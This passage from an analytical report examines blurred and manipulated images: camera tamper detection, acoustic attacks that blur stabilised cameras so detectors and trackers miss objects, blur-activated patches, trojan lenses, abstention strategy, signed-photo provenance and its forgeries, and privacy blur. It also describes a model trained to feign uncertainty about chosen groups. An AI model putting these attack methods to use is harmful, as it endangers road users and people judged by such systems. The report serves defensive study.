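A moving reference has a different weakness, which is that it can adapt to a blurred view. Suppose the software updates it once a minute with α = 0.95. After someone turns the focus ring, the blurred frames gradually lower the reference, and after about 20 minutes the count is no longer below 70 per cent of it. The software would then treat the blurred view as normal, and might report tampering when somebody restores the focus. Mantini and Shah call this drift, and note that a common remedy is to update the reference only with frames the software has judged normal.

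That remedy doesn't stop gradual tampering. If the detail falls by 1 per cent a minute, each frame still has at least 80 per cent of the detail in the moving reference, so the software judges every frame normal. After two hours, only 30 per cent of the original detail remains. Dust builds up even more slowly, so the software misses it too. A second, fixed reference would catch both, but it would also raise more alarms when dusk or snow changes the scene.

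### Fog, darkness and other innocent causes

The table shows what each feature would typically do in seven situations.

| Event | Fine detail | Histogram | Alignment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or paint over the lens | Almost gone | Narrow | Not measurable | Until someone clears it |
| Lens out of focus | Reduced | Similar | Unchanged | Until someone refocuses it |
| Camera turned | Different places | May change | Shifted | Until someone turns it back |
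| Lorry close to the camera | Reduced | Often narrow | Partly lost | Seconds |
| Fog or heavy rain | Reduced, mostly far away | Narrower | Unchanged | Minutes to hours |
| Lights switched off | Reduced | Narrow and dark | Hard to measure | Until the lights return |
| Failed autofocus | Reduced | Similar | Unchanged | Until the camera refocuses |

Failed autofocus looks exactly like deliberate defocus. Mantini and Shah report that cameras which switch between day and night modes refocus at each switch and sometimes fail, so a loss of focus at dusk is weaker evidence of tampering than one at noon. Fog is easier to distinguish from tampering, because it hides distant buildings before nearby cars and affects every outdoor camera on the site. Leaves growing in front of a lens can look like a partial cover, and strong wind can turn a camera so that it looks as if someone moved it.

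Hagui and colleagues compared six methods on 41 video clips that they recorded themselves or took from YouTube. The clips included moving people and sudden and slow changes of light. Entropy alone was right 71.5 per cent of the time, the defocus rule 87.5 per cent, and a method based on changed edge pixels 95.2 per cent. Their own combination of methods reached 97.2 per cent.

These percentages probably rest on very few events. Hagui and colleagues give the number 7 beside one of the 87.5 per cent results, which suggests seven correct answers out of eight. They also list a "false detection rate", but for nearly every method this rate and the success rate add up to 100 per cent. It therefore seems to be the share of wrong answers, not a measure of how often a camera would raise a false alarm in a normal week.

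An operator needs that figure more than any other. If each of an airport's 3,000 cameras raised one false alarm a month, staff would have to handle about 100 a day. Hagui and colleagues do describe what caused false alarms. The entropy rule flagged large passing objects as a covered lens, and another method flagged a camera turn when several objects moved at once.

### Dirty and blocked lenses on vehicles

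A camera on a moving car has no fixed scene to compare with and is exposed to far more dirt. In *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) examined the parts of a vehicle camera and listed 26 ways it can fail. Fourteen can affect the lens, including dirt, rain, ice, condensation, sand, a cracked lens and a broken stabiliser. They found remedies for almost every individual failure, but no system that dealt with all of them. They could not rate how likely each failure was because they found no data.

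Dirt is easier to detect because it stays in the same place in the frame while the scene moves past. Software could add up the edge strength in each small block of the image over ten minutes of driving. Trees, kerbs and other cars pass through most blocks, so a block that stays smooth the whole time is probably behind mud or a drop of water. The method would need exceptions for areas that normally show only sky or the car's own bonnet.

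When something blocks part of a car camera's view, the system has to stop relying on that part, whether or not somebody blocked it on purpose. Mud from the road is a far more common cause than sabotage.

### How sound can blur a picture

Someone can also blur a camera's pictures without touching it. Many cameras contain a stabiliser, which shifts the lens or the image sensor to cancel hand tremor or car vibration. It relies on inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Each inertial sensor contains a tiny mass on springs and detects motion from how the mass moves.

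Sound at the right pitch makes the mass inside the stabiliser's motion sensor vibrate even when the camera is still. The sensor's circuits read the position of the mass only at intervals, so a very fast vibration can look like a slow movement, much as the spokes of a wheel can seem to turn slowly in a film. The stabiliser then compensates for movement that never happened, which blurs the picture.

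This is induced blur, which leaves the grain in place, so the missing-grain test for software blur does not detect it. Some cameras also stabilise electronically, shifting and resampling frames after recording them. In those cameras, false readings may leave software traces, but ordinary electronic stabilisation leaves them too.

In 2021, Ji, Cheng and colleagues showed in *Poltergeist* that an attacker could use this effect against programs that detect objects on the road. They first simulated the attack on 400 road pictures, searching for blur that made each of five detectors miss an object, report one that wasn't there, or confuse one object with another. They then placed a speaker about 10 centimetres from a phone in a car driving at 20 to 30 kilometres an hour. For each scene, they took a clear picture, calculated the blur they wanted and recorded a five-second video with the speaker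 on.

Hiding an object was much easier than creating or changing one. In the car, the attack hid its target in 98.3 per cent of frames, created a chosen object in 43.7 per cent and changed one object into another in 43.1 per cent. The last two figures are averages of widely varying results. For example, the researchers created a false bus in 75.7 per cent of frames at a crossroads, but a false truck in only 17.1 per cent on a city lane.

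The 98.3 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from four videos of 150 similar frames each. Ji and colleagues also ran the detector on the recordings afterwards and did not test a self-driving car's built-in cameras. Their experiment shows that sound can blur a stabilised phone camera's images enough to hide a car, but it gives little indication of how often an attack on a real vehicle would work.

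### Patches that need blur to work

Blur alone had much less effect in a later experiment. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) used sound to blur a phone camera's view of an ordinary stop sign, and the detector missed the sign in only 3.3 per cent of frames. They did not tailor the blur to each scene, which may explain much of the difference from the 2021 result.

Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that combines blur with a printed patch. The patch has little effect on a detector when the picture is clear, but when the camera blurs the pattern in a particular way, the detector misses a stop sign or reports one that isn't there. They measured the blur that sound could produce, then adjusted the pattern until the detector failed with that blur and worked without it.

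Researchers tested the patches on closed roads with a phone mounted on a small autonomous vehicle. When the patch was designed for the detector in use, it hid the stop sign in every frame of the best 150 consecutive frames. Patches designed to create a false stop sign succeeded in an average of 86.4 per cent of frames over their best 150. Choosing the best frames makes the attack look more effective, but 150 frames last five seconds, which is long enough to affect how a car drives.

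Ordinary driving rarely activated the patches. At three low speeds, the average rate of accidental activation was 0.6 per cent for patches that hid a sign and 1.1 per cent for those that created one. A survey vehicle could therefore drive past a patch without revealing it. An inspector could artificially blur the recorded frames and check whether the detector's output changes, but would have to try many kinds of blur, because in one simulation strong blur activated a patch up to 97 per cent of the time in some directions and never in others.

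### The 2026 experiments

Recent work has moved from single pictures to tracking, in which software follows a person or vehicle from frame to frame. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) attacked drones whose camera sits on a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps it level. False readings make the gimbal turn the camera. The tracker is designed for targets that move smoothly through the picture, so after a sudden turn it may lock on to somebody standing nearby.

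The researchers simulated the attack on five trackers, using the measured responses of two commercial gimbals. They then tested it on a real drone camera on a laboratory bench, with the sound source attached to the gimbal or a few centimetres away. In the flight test, the drone hovered about 5 metres above the ground with a sound source fixed to its gimbal, so an attacker would need access to the drone beforehand.

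In *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked entirely in simulation. They added simulated acoustic blur to videos of pedestrians and adjusted it with full access to the tracking network. Their main measure, HOTA, combines how well a tracker finds people with how well it keeps their identities apart.

Sound can also shake a camera that has no stabiliser. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) fixed a webcam rigidly to a speaker, played audible sound and filmed a monitor showing 100 photographs. They suspect that the sound moved the lightweight lens assembly that the webcam shifts to focus.

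| Study | Simulation | Laboratory | Moving vehicle or flying drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Hid 100% of objects | Not tested | Hid the target in 98.3% of frames |
| Zhu and colleagues, patch with blur | Hid the object in 86 to 99% of cases | Not tested | Hid the sign in 100% of frames in the best run |
| Li and colleagues | Switched target in 75.0% of trials, switched or lost it in 93.6% | 81% and 97% | 60% and 80% |
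| Bouzidi and colleagues | HOTA fell from 55.1 to 36.2 in the worst case | Not tested | Not tested |
| Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues | Not tested | Detection rate fell by nearly 10% | Not tested |

Li and colleagues report an overall success rate of 95.5 per cent for their physical experiments, counting lost targets as well as switched ones. Only about one in eleven of these trials, shown in the last column of the table, involved a flying drone. A lost target is poor evidence of an attack, because in their simulations of strong, gusty wind, one tracker lost its target in 75 per cent of trials without an attack.

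The paper argues that low-pitched sound travels further than ultrasound and could work at long range. But in the webcam experiment, the webcam was attached to the speaker and shook with it, so the result doesn't show that sound crossing a room would have the same effect. The detector's performance also fell in only two bands of frequencies, and at other pitches it worked about as well as in silence.

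In Bouzidi and colleagues' study, each simulated disturbance lasted three frames, roughly a tenth of a second, yet in one example the tracker had still not recovered the pedestrians' identities 15 frames later. A tamper detector that waits half a minute before raising an alarm, and so ignores passing lorries, would ignore this disturbance too. Detecting brief blur therefore requires a faster check, which will have less evidence to work with. The damage depends heavily on the tracker. On the same crowded videos, a tracker with a separate object detector lost only about 5 points.

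### Comparing motion sensors with the picture

If false readings caused the blur, the motion sensor data may not match the picture. For example, a drone's gyroscope, which measures rotation, may sit beside the camera on the gimbal. When the camera really turns right at 20 degrees a second, the gyroscope registers the turn and the scene moves left across the picture.

Now suppose that sound adds a false reading of 20 degrees a second to the right. The gimbal turns the camera left until the gyroscope reads about zero. The picture, however, shows the scene moving. With a focal length equivalent to 1,000 pixels and 30 frames a second, it shifts by about

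1,000 · 0.349 / 30 ≈ 12 pixels per frame

where 0.349 is 20 degrees in radians. Software that estimates the camera's motion from the picture, a technique called visual odometry, could notice the contradiction.

Li and colleagues propose this check because it needs only the existing camera and a software update, but they did not test it. They point out that an attacker might manipulate both the gyroscope reading and the motion estimate so that the two agree. A bus that fills the view could make them disagree without any attack, and the software might be unable to estimate motion in a dark or featureless scene.

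The check also has to suit the type of stabiliser. In a phone that moves its lens to cancel shaking, the gyroscope should register a trembling hand while the picture stays still. If the picture shakes in step with the gyroscope even though the stabiliser is working, that is suspicious. A broken stabiliser, which Ceccarelli and Secci list among ordinary failures, might look similar.

Software that only compares the positions of objects in successive frames could miss this blur. Zhu and colleagues made the false motion repeat with every exposure, so each frame could be smeared in the same way without the scene appearing to move between frames. To detect this, the software would have to estimate the blur inside each frame and compare it with the sensor readings during that exposure.

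If a loudspeaker, a person or a passing train shakes the whole camera, the check does not flag it, because a working gyroscope measures the movement correctly and its readings match the motion in the picture. If sound moves only the lens inside the camera, as may have happened with the webcam, the picture shakes more than the gyroscope indicates. The check could detect that mismatch, but many webcams have no gyroscope.

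A second camera allows a comparison without motion sensors. If two cameras film the same junction and only one picture is blurred, fog is unlikely, but dirt, a fault or interference could explain it. Different camera models are preferable because a single tone is less likely to disturb both. Zhu and colleagues found that their two phones responded to different frequencies. Ji and colleagues suggest comparing the camera with radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They also suggest a microphone, but it would have to pick up ultrasound, and the system would have to recognise a suspicious tone. Loudness alone is a poor clue, because speech and white noise of equal volume had little effect on the phone's sensors.

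None of the reliable studies measured how well any of these comparisons detects an attack. Zhu and colleagues tested a different kind of defence, which simplifies the picture before detection, for example by compressing or smoothing it. Strong settings stopped some attacks but also made the detector worse at its normal task. They also suggest comparing each frame's quality with that of the previous frame. This might reveal when blur begins, but not blur that then stays constant.

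### Doubled edges

The shape of the blur can also provide evidence. When something vibrates at a steady pitch, its position follows a sine wave:

x = a · sin(2πt / P)

Here a is the greatest distance from the centre and P is the time for one full cycle. The speed at position x is

(2π / P) · √(a² − x²)

which is greatest in the middle and zero at the two ends, where the motion reverses. Light collects where the movement is slow. The image passes each position twice per cycle, so the share of the exposure that falls on each pixel of the path is 2 / (P · speed), or

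1 / (π · √(a² − x²))

Suppose the path is 20 pixels long, so a = 10. The outermost two pixels at each end make up a fifth of the path but receive 41 per cent of the light, while the middle four pixels receive 13 per cent. With steady motion, each group would receive 20 per cent. A thin bright line therefore appears as two lines with a faint band between them, and a single edge looks doubled.

The same difference appears in the image's spatial frequencies, some of which motion blur removes completely. The three lowest missing frequencies are in the ratio 1:2:3 for steady motion and about 1:2.3:3.6 for sinusoidal motion. An examiner can compare these ratios without knowing how far the image moved, although noise and compression may hide which frequencies are missing.

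A fixed camera makes the examination easier because its stored reference may show the same scene without blur. Zhu and colleagues used such a pair of pictures to estimate the kernel h. They searched for the h that minimises

‖u − (v^γ ∗ h)^(1/γ)‖

where v is the clear picture, u is the blurred one and γ = 2.2 approximately reverses the camera's tone curve, so that the calculation blurs light rather than finished pixel values. They did this to design their attack, but a defender could use the same calculation to look for a kernel with two bright ends.

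Doubled edges would show that something vibrated but not why, since a phone on a motorcycle or a camera near a large fan could also produce them. They also appear only if the exposure includes at least about half a vibration cycle, from one end of the path to the other. A shorter exposure may catch only the fast middle of the motion, which looks like ordinary motion blur. None of the acoustic studies tested doubled edges as a way to detect an attack.

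### A lens made to mislead

An attacker in the supply chain could permanently change a camera's blur. Boloor, Wu and colleagues simulated this in *Can Optical Trojans Assist Adversarial Perturbations?* (2021), using a patterned filter hidden in the lens aperture to change the blur kernel. The altered lens would affect most pictures only modestly, but would help a printed patch make a classifier give the wrong answer.

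The researchers adjusted the kernel and the patches in turn, balancing the success of the attack against accuracy on pictures without a patch. In one test, the patch was meant to make the classifier mistake a German shepherd for a garbage truck. It succeeded on 42 per cent of pictures with a normal lens and 68 per cent with the altered one. Accuracy on pictures without a patch fell from 84 to 76 per cent, which a buyer who tested the camera carefully might notice.

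Boloor and colleagues also proposed a way to detect the lens. A technician photographs a calibration pattern, estimates the kernel k and finds the Gaussian k_G with the same centre and variance. The score is

‖k − k_G‖ / W

where W is the width of the kernel. The method rejects the lens if the score is above a threshold.

In a row of three pixels, a kernel that spreads the light evenly, with weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, has a distance of 0.22 from the matching Gaussian. A kernel that splits the light between the two ends, with weights of 1/2, 0 and 1/2, has a distance of 0.55. The second kernel resembles the doubled line from a vibrating camera, so the technician has to make sure the camera is still during the test.

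The method classified every simulated kernel correctly. Boloor and colleagues calculated the threshold from the kernels in their collection, so this result shows that the two groups did not overlap, but it doesn't show how the method would perform on new lenses. Their normal kernels were discs and regular polygons. Lee and colleagues' simulations of 700 lens designs produced lopsided, intricate kernels near the edge of the frame, and a threshold based on simple shapes might reject some of those lenses.

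Boloor and colleagues did not build the malicious lens, and the attacker in their study did not try to evade the test. An adaptive attacker could design the lens to also minimise the kernel's distance from a Gaussian. The kernel might then pass the test, but it would probably help the patch less, and Boloor and colleagues did not measure how effective the attack would still be.

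## What should a system do with an image it cannot judge?

A system that can't tell whether an image is deceptive can accept it, reject it, ask for a new one, send it to a person, or make its decision without the image. The best choice depends on how likely deception is and how much harm each mistake would do, and it may change once senders learn how the system responds.

### How likely is a blurred upload to be evasive?

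In Yuan and colleagues' study of two Chinese platforms, about 0.108 per cent of images were evasive advertisements, and 19 per cent of those were blurred. At these rates, a million uploads include 1,080 evasive images, of which about 205 are blurred. Nobody counted the blurred images among the rest, so assume 5 per cent, which gives 49,946. The probability that a blurred image is evasive is then

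205 / (205 + 49,946) ≈ 0.4 per cent

Blur is almost four times as common among evasive images as among ordinary ones, yet 243 of every 244 blurred images are innocent.

A test for software blur can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 98 per cent of software-blurred images and 2 per cent of lens-blurred ones, and that the advertisers blurred all their images in software. How far the test narrows the search then depends on how much innocent blur also comes from software.

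| Images per million uploads | Evasive | Innocent | Probability of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 205 | 49,946 | 0.4% |
| Flagged, if all innocent blur comes from lenses | 201 | 999 | 17% |
| Flagged, if 30% of innocent blur comes from software | 201 | 15,383 | 1.3% |

In the last row, the test detects software blur as well as before, but software blur is now a poor sign of evasion because portrait mode and similar features also produce it. The 98 per cent accuracy is also a high estimate, because McCloskey and colleagues reached it only on portrait-mode pictures.

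Evasive images may also be rarer elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues found a rate of about one in 13,000 on Twitter, and at that rate the 17 per cent in the middle row would fall to 1.4 per cent.

### Putting a price on each mistake

Researchers have studied programs that can decline to answer since the 1970s, according to *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025). A program may abstain because an image is ambiguous, such as a blurred license plate that could match several numbers, or because the image is unlike anything in its training data. Its designers can assign a penalty to each outcome, set the share of images it must judge, or cap its error rate.

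With costs, the rule is simple. Alkarmi, Huang and Liu (2025), in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, state it as abstaining whenever the expected loss from a decision is greater than the cost of abstaining. Let p be the probability that an image is evasive, A the cost of accepting an evasive image, B the cost of rejecting an innocent one, and R the cost of a review by a person who always finds the right answer. Review is the cheapest option when

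p · A > R and (1 − p) · B > R

Suppose A is $20, B is $5 and R is $0.50. Review is then worthwhile when p is between 2.5 and 90 per cent. At 0.4 per cent, accepting the image costs 8 cents on average, so the platform should accept it. At 17 per cent, accepting costs $3.35 and rejecting $4.16, so a person should review it. At 1.3 per cent, accepting is cheapest again. With these assumed prices, whether a flagged image is worth reviewing depends only on how popular portrait mode is.

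Human reviewers make mistakes, and a person looking at a blurred image may be no better able to judge it than the model was. Review helps when the person can see other evidence, such as the sender's other uploads or the original file.

### How attackers respond

Each response gives a deceptive sender a different opportunity.

| Response | Main cost | Attacker's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Deceptive images get through | Blur whatever the system would object to |
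| Reject | Honest people lose a post or a claim | Blur just little enough to pass, or hide the content another way |
| Ask for a new image | Delay, and some honest people give up | Use each refusal to improve the next attempt |
| Send to a person | Staff time and exposure to harmful pictures | Flood the queue with unclear images |
| Decide without the image | Less accurate decisions | Withhold the image whenever it would hurt |

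Asking for another picture works best when the system controls how the sender takes it. An insurer's app can open the camera, tell the user to move closer, and upload the result directly, which leaves little opportunity to edit it. Limiting the number of attempts makes it harder to find the acceptance threshold by trial and error.

Asking for a second photograph also gives evidence of whether a claimant is being deceptive. Suppose 10 of 100 blurred claim photographs are deceptive, and 90 per cent of honest claimants send a clear replacement but only 20 per cent of deceptive ones do. That leaves nine honest and eight deceptive claimants who have not sent a clear picture, so the probability of deception in this group is 47 per cent, up from 10 per cent. This is a good reason to send an inspector, even though more than half of the group are honest.

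Human review queues are vulnerable because people can review only so many images. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes an attack by Lorenz and colleagues that corrupts a model's training data so that many inputs trigger its fallback, which can force the operator to rely on expensive human work. If blur alone sends an image to review, an attacker who uploads thousands of blurred pictures can overload the reviewers without tampering with the model. Limits on each account help, but an advertiser with 1,000 accounts can spread the uploads across them.

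Alkarmi and colleagues analysed abstention as a game in which the decision-maker announces a rule and applicants then choose whether to make themselves look better than they are. In their main example, true quality x is spread evenly from −2 to 2, and applicants deserve acceptance if x is above zero. Appearing better by d lowers an applicant's payoff by γd², and acceptance raises it by 1, so nobody will exaggerate their quality by more than K = 1/√γ. The system accepts apparent scores of at least T, rejects those of −T or less, and abstains in between.

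When K = 1, a system that never abstains wrongly accepts a quarter of all applicants, because everyone between −1 and 0 alters their image to appear acceptable. If the system sets T at 1, those applicants can no longer reach the threshold, so it abstains on them instead. If each abstention counts as a loss of 0.2, the average loss falls from 0.25 to 0.05.

When the penalty for abstaining is above 0.5, the best threshold is T = 0.5. Applicants with true scores between −0.5 and 0 still get through, but those between −1 and −0.5 can't, so they don't try. This halves the number of wrong acceptances, and the system never abstains because nobody's apparent score falls in the middle band.

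The improvement partly burdens honest people. With T at 1, applicants between 0 and 1 deserve acceptance but must also work to look better, and for somebody just above 0 that effort cancels almost all the benefit of being accepted. The loss in the model counts only the decision-maker's losses. With photographs, the equivalent is a person with an old phone who has to borrow a newer one or travel to an office.

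Deterrence also depends on two conditions that blur may not meet. First, manipulation must take effort or make the applicant give something up, and in this example abstention makes no difference once K exceeds 4. Blurring a picture takes almost no effort, although an advertiser loses something if the blur makes the picture useless to its intended audience. Second, the applicant must gain nothing when the system abstains. If a platform keeps an unclear advertisement online until a reviewer reaches it, a day online may be enough for the advertiser.

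### Blur as withheld information

Someone who blurs the date on a document is withholding the date. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, withholding information doesn't work, because the audience assumes the worst.

Suppose five claimants have documents that would justify payments of 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20. If all five blurred them, the insurer could pay each the average, 60. The claimants with 100 and 80 would do better to show theirs. The average of the remaining three is 40, so the claimant with 60 also shows the document. The average then falls to 30, so the claimant with 40 does the same, and only the document worth 20 stays blurred. Economists call this process unravelling, and it means the insurer can treat a blurred document as worth 20.

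The argument requires that everyone can show the evidence at no cost and that the audience knows this. Honest people with poor cameras break that condition. Suppose the documents are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a share q of claimants can't take a clear picture whatever their document is worth. The others blur theirs if it is worth less than the insurer would pay for a blurred one. The payment that equals the average value of all the blurred documents is

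100 · √q / (1 + √q)

When q, the share of claimants with poor cameras, is 20 per cent, the system pays about 31 for a blurred picture. Claimants whose documents are worth less than 31 can gain by blurring them, and honest claimants with poor cameras make up 45 per cent of those who send blurred pictures. When q is 1 per cent, the payment falls to 9 and the honest share to 10 per cent. Better cameras therefore make concealment less profitable, but they also leave the few honest claimants who still have poor cameras worse off, because their documents are still worth 50 on average.

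Disclosure can cause other harms, such as exposing a bystander or a home address. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses another exception, where the sender doesn't know what the audience wants to see. Someone who posts a picture of a protest may blur a banner because they can't predict whether a moderator will treat it as news or as incitement.

### Classifiers that do not reward concealment

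A program trained on past images can give people a reason to blur theirs, even if few did so before. Suppose an insurer's records contain 870 documents with a valid date, 80 with an expired one, and 50 that were accidentally too blurred to read. Of those 50, 40 were valid. Accepting blurred dates would have caused 10 errors and rejecting them 40, so a program trained on these records would learn to accept them. If the holders of the 80 expired documents notice this and blur theirs, accepting blurred dates would cause 90 errors. Rejecting them would then cause fewer errors, but it would still turn away 40 people with valid documents.

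*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with university admissions. American applicants can take the SAT, the ACT or both, and may report only their better score. The university can't distinguish an applicant who hid a bad SAT score from one who never took the SAT. If it accepts applicants who report only a high ACT score, it in effect also accepts those with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, because they can leave out the SAT. In the paper's example, the most accurate rule rejects both groups, including honest applicants who took only the ACT and did well.

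They call a classifier truthful if hiding information never improves the result:

f(x) ≥ f(x′)

where x is the full information, x′ is the same information with parts removed, and f is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. A truthful classifier can accept a blurred picture only if it would accept every picture that could have produced that blur. For slight blur this may be reasonable. For a face or a plate reduced to a smudge, almost anything could lie underneath, so the classifier has to reject the picture or accept nearly everything.

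Krishnaswamy and colleagues developed three methods that meet this condition. MINCUT weighs the errors on both sides, as in the expired-date example, and finds the best rule if the true frequencies are known. Hill-Climbing trains a separate classifier for each of several sets of features. Each classifier rejects anyone who lacks a feature in its set, and each applicant gets the most favourable result from all the classifiers. The third method changes logistic regression, a standard way to turn a weighted sum into a probability, so that every feature and weight is positive and leaving out a feature can only lower the total.

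An insurer could apply the last idea by scoring a photograph on what it establishes, such as that the plate matches the policy or that the damage is visible. A blurred detail would add nothing to the score, but the claimant could raise it with other evidence. The methods treat each piece of information as either present or missing, but a blurred detail can be partly legible, so the insurer would still have to choose how legible a detail must be to count.

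If every honest person could provide every feature, the insurer wouldn't need these methods. It could reject anybody who left something out, as Krishnaswamy and colleagues note.

### When people have a right to withhold

Deciding without the image is most appealing when the image was optional. In *I Prefer Not To Say*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022) consider a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. People who use the app tend to exercise more, so the insurer could infer that customers who refuse it probably exercise less, and charge them more. In experiments on real data, they found that the predicted outcomes for people who withheld optional data could be almost 20 per cent worse than their other data justified.

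Leemann and colleagues propose giving a person who shares no extra data the best prediction for everyone with the same basic characteristics, including those who did share. People who share extra data get a prediction that uses it. The researchers proved that no model can be more accurate without drawing conclusions from the refusal to share.

This is almost the opposite of unravelling. It lets anyone whose data would raise their price withhold the data and pay the average, which a truthful classifier would prevent. The disagreement is about entitlement. A customer doesn't owe the insurer a record of their morning runs, so they shouldn't be charged for refusing to share it. But a claimant who wants payment for a dented door has to show that the dent exists, and an unreadable picture doesn't show it. Even then, the insurer can conclude that the claim lacks evidence without concluding that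 the claimant is lying.

### Signed photographs

A system would have less to infer if it had a reliable history of the file. A provenance record is signed data on which device or program made an image and how it was changed. The best-known format, Content Credentials, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft.

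The camera computes a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if the pixels do. It signs the hash with a secret key, along with statements about how it made the picture. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If somebody blurs a number plate in a program that ignores the C2PA format, the hash no longer matches. A program that supports the format adds the edit to the history and signs the new version. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checking tool calls a record "valid" if it is intact and "trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's list.

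If a blurred photograph was signed at capture and has not changed since, later editing did not cause the blur, but the camera's own portrait mode or grease on the lens could have.

Apple's version, introduced with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026, goes further. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes how the sensor signs its raw data before demosaicing or compression. Apple's servers later check the signature and turn the data into a viewable reference image, which the user keeps beside the ordinary photograph. If the user blurs a plate in software, it stays sharp in the reference image, so an insurer can compare the two without measuring noise. Gregory, who has campaigned for such features for more than a decade and received a briefing from Apple before the launch, considers this the most reliable method so far.

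Few people can use these systems yet. C2PA began certifying products in June 2025 and had approved 54 products from 31 companies by 14 May 2026. C2PA (2026) announced in July that TikTok had joined its steering committee. According to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026), users have to turn on Apple's feature, and at launch they could not take reference images in China or the European Union.

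Other makers differ widely. Digitec's *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos* reports that Google's current Pixel phones sign every picture from the camera app by default, while Sony's service supports ten camera models and requires an annual licence. Sony opened the service to individual photographers on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Camera World's *Sony launches new image authenticity proof service*. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added records only to pictures edited with AI, which PetaPixel criticised in *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025).

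How much a missing record can reveal depends on this uneven adoption. If 10 per cent of honest photographs carry a record and no manipulated ones do, a missing record multiplies the odds of manipulation by only 1.1. If 95 per cent of honest photographs carried one, a missing record would multiply the odds by 20. Records also disappear by accident, such as when someone takes a screenshot. C2PA advises caution with any file that lacks a valid record, but *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) more precisely treats the origin of such a file as unresolved. C2PA's remedy for lost records is to add an invisible watermark to the picture or store a fingerprint of its content, so that a tool can find the record again.

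### Stolen keys and photographs of screens

A signature is only as reliable as the device and key that produce it. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a photographer known as Horshack found a way to make a Nikon Z6 III sign images fraudulently. The camera applied the key itself, so he didn't need to steal it. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, the documents used to verify its keys.

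Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that C2PA's rules don't require checking tools to look for revoked certificates, so a forgery can pass even after revocation. Months after Nikon revoked its certificates, one approved tool reported an AI image signed by the camera as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. An attacker with a stolen key would benefit from the same gap.

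Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the time stamp on a signed picture and changed the recorded location of a Pixel 10 Pro photograph. The tools they tested did not detect either change, and either could matter in an insurance claim. Some C2PA records also expire. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had altered the file. Golaszewski and colleagues consider C2PA promising but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

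Even with perfect cryptography, someone can display a manipulated picture on a screen and photograph it, and the camera will add a valid signature to the new photograph. *Origin Lens* (2026) calls this the analog hole and lists it as an open problem. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) advertises a depth check that distinguishes a solid subject from a flat screen. That should help with a photograph of a damaged car, but probably less with a passport page, which is also flat. Gregory notes that Apple's technical description doesn't specify whether its fraud checks test for pictures of screens.

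Some of the strongest advocates of signed images work for companies that sell the technology. Ibrahim (2026), head of public affairs at one such company, Truepic, argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that companies and governments should use authenticated images for every consequential AI decision. He cites a Verisk survey in which 99 per cent of insurers had encountered manipulated or AI-altered documents and only 32 per cent felt very confident about detecting deepfakes. The survey shows that the problem is widespread among insurers, but it doesn't measure what share of claims is fraudulent, which insurers need for the base-rate calculation.

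At present, a valid record is more useful for speeding up acceptance than as a requirement for it. An insurer could let claimants with signed photographs skip some checks and let the others show the damage to an inspector. Refusing every unsigned photograph would mainly turn away people whose phones don't sign their pictures.

### Privacy blur and false accusations

Human rights groups blur the faces of children, witnesses and bystanders in published evidence, as anlen and Ivens describe in *AI Can Rebuild Blurred Faces, So How Do We Protect People Now?* (2026). A black square would hide more, but blur preserves context and keeps a human presence in the picture.

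They also warn that blur may no longer protect anyone. When they ran a published photograph of two children through commercial AI tools, the tools produced plausible faces. They did not establish that the faces were correct, but even an invented face may suggest a person's age or ethnicity, or lead others to accuse a stranger who resembles it. Experts told them to cover identifying details completely. Another suggestion was to replace the face with a generated one before blurring it, so that reversing the blur would reveal only the substitute.

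A detector may correctly flag that last picture as AI-edited, even though the edit deceives nobody about what happened. A platform can reduce such conflicts by offering its own blurring tool and recording where the user applied it. Content Credentials can also record redactions in their edit history. But a provenance record may endanger a witness if it reveals who took the picture and where. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and the suppression of speech.

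The usual request for the unblurred original is reasonable when an insurer is examining a claimant's own car, but dangerous when a platform is examining footage of a protest, because the platform would be asking the sender to reveal the faces they were trying to protect.

Even a test with a low false-positive rate can make many false accusations when it checks many images. McCloskey and colleagues mention 30 billion images shared on Instagram. If lenses had blurred 5 per cent of them, a test with a 2 per cent false-positive rate would wrongly flag 30 million. Mistakes also tend to affect the same people repeatedly, such as those with a cheap phone, a tremor or a badly lit home.

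*Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates that a dishonest company could train a model to be artificially unsure about chosen groups while remaining accurate for everyone else. The company could then delay or refuse those groups' applications and blame the model's uncertainty. The paper also proposes comparing the model's confidence with how often it is right, which can expose artificially low confidence. Even an honest company should record whose images its system declines to judge and how those cases end.

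The message to the sender should state only what the system has established, such as "We can't read the date on this document," so that an honest person knows what to fix. A message like "We detected manipulation" may be false, and a deceptive sender learns from it which test to avoid next time.
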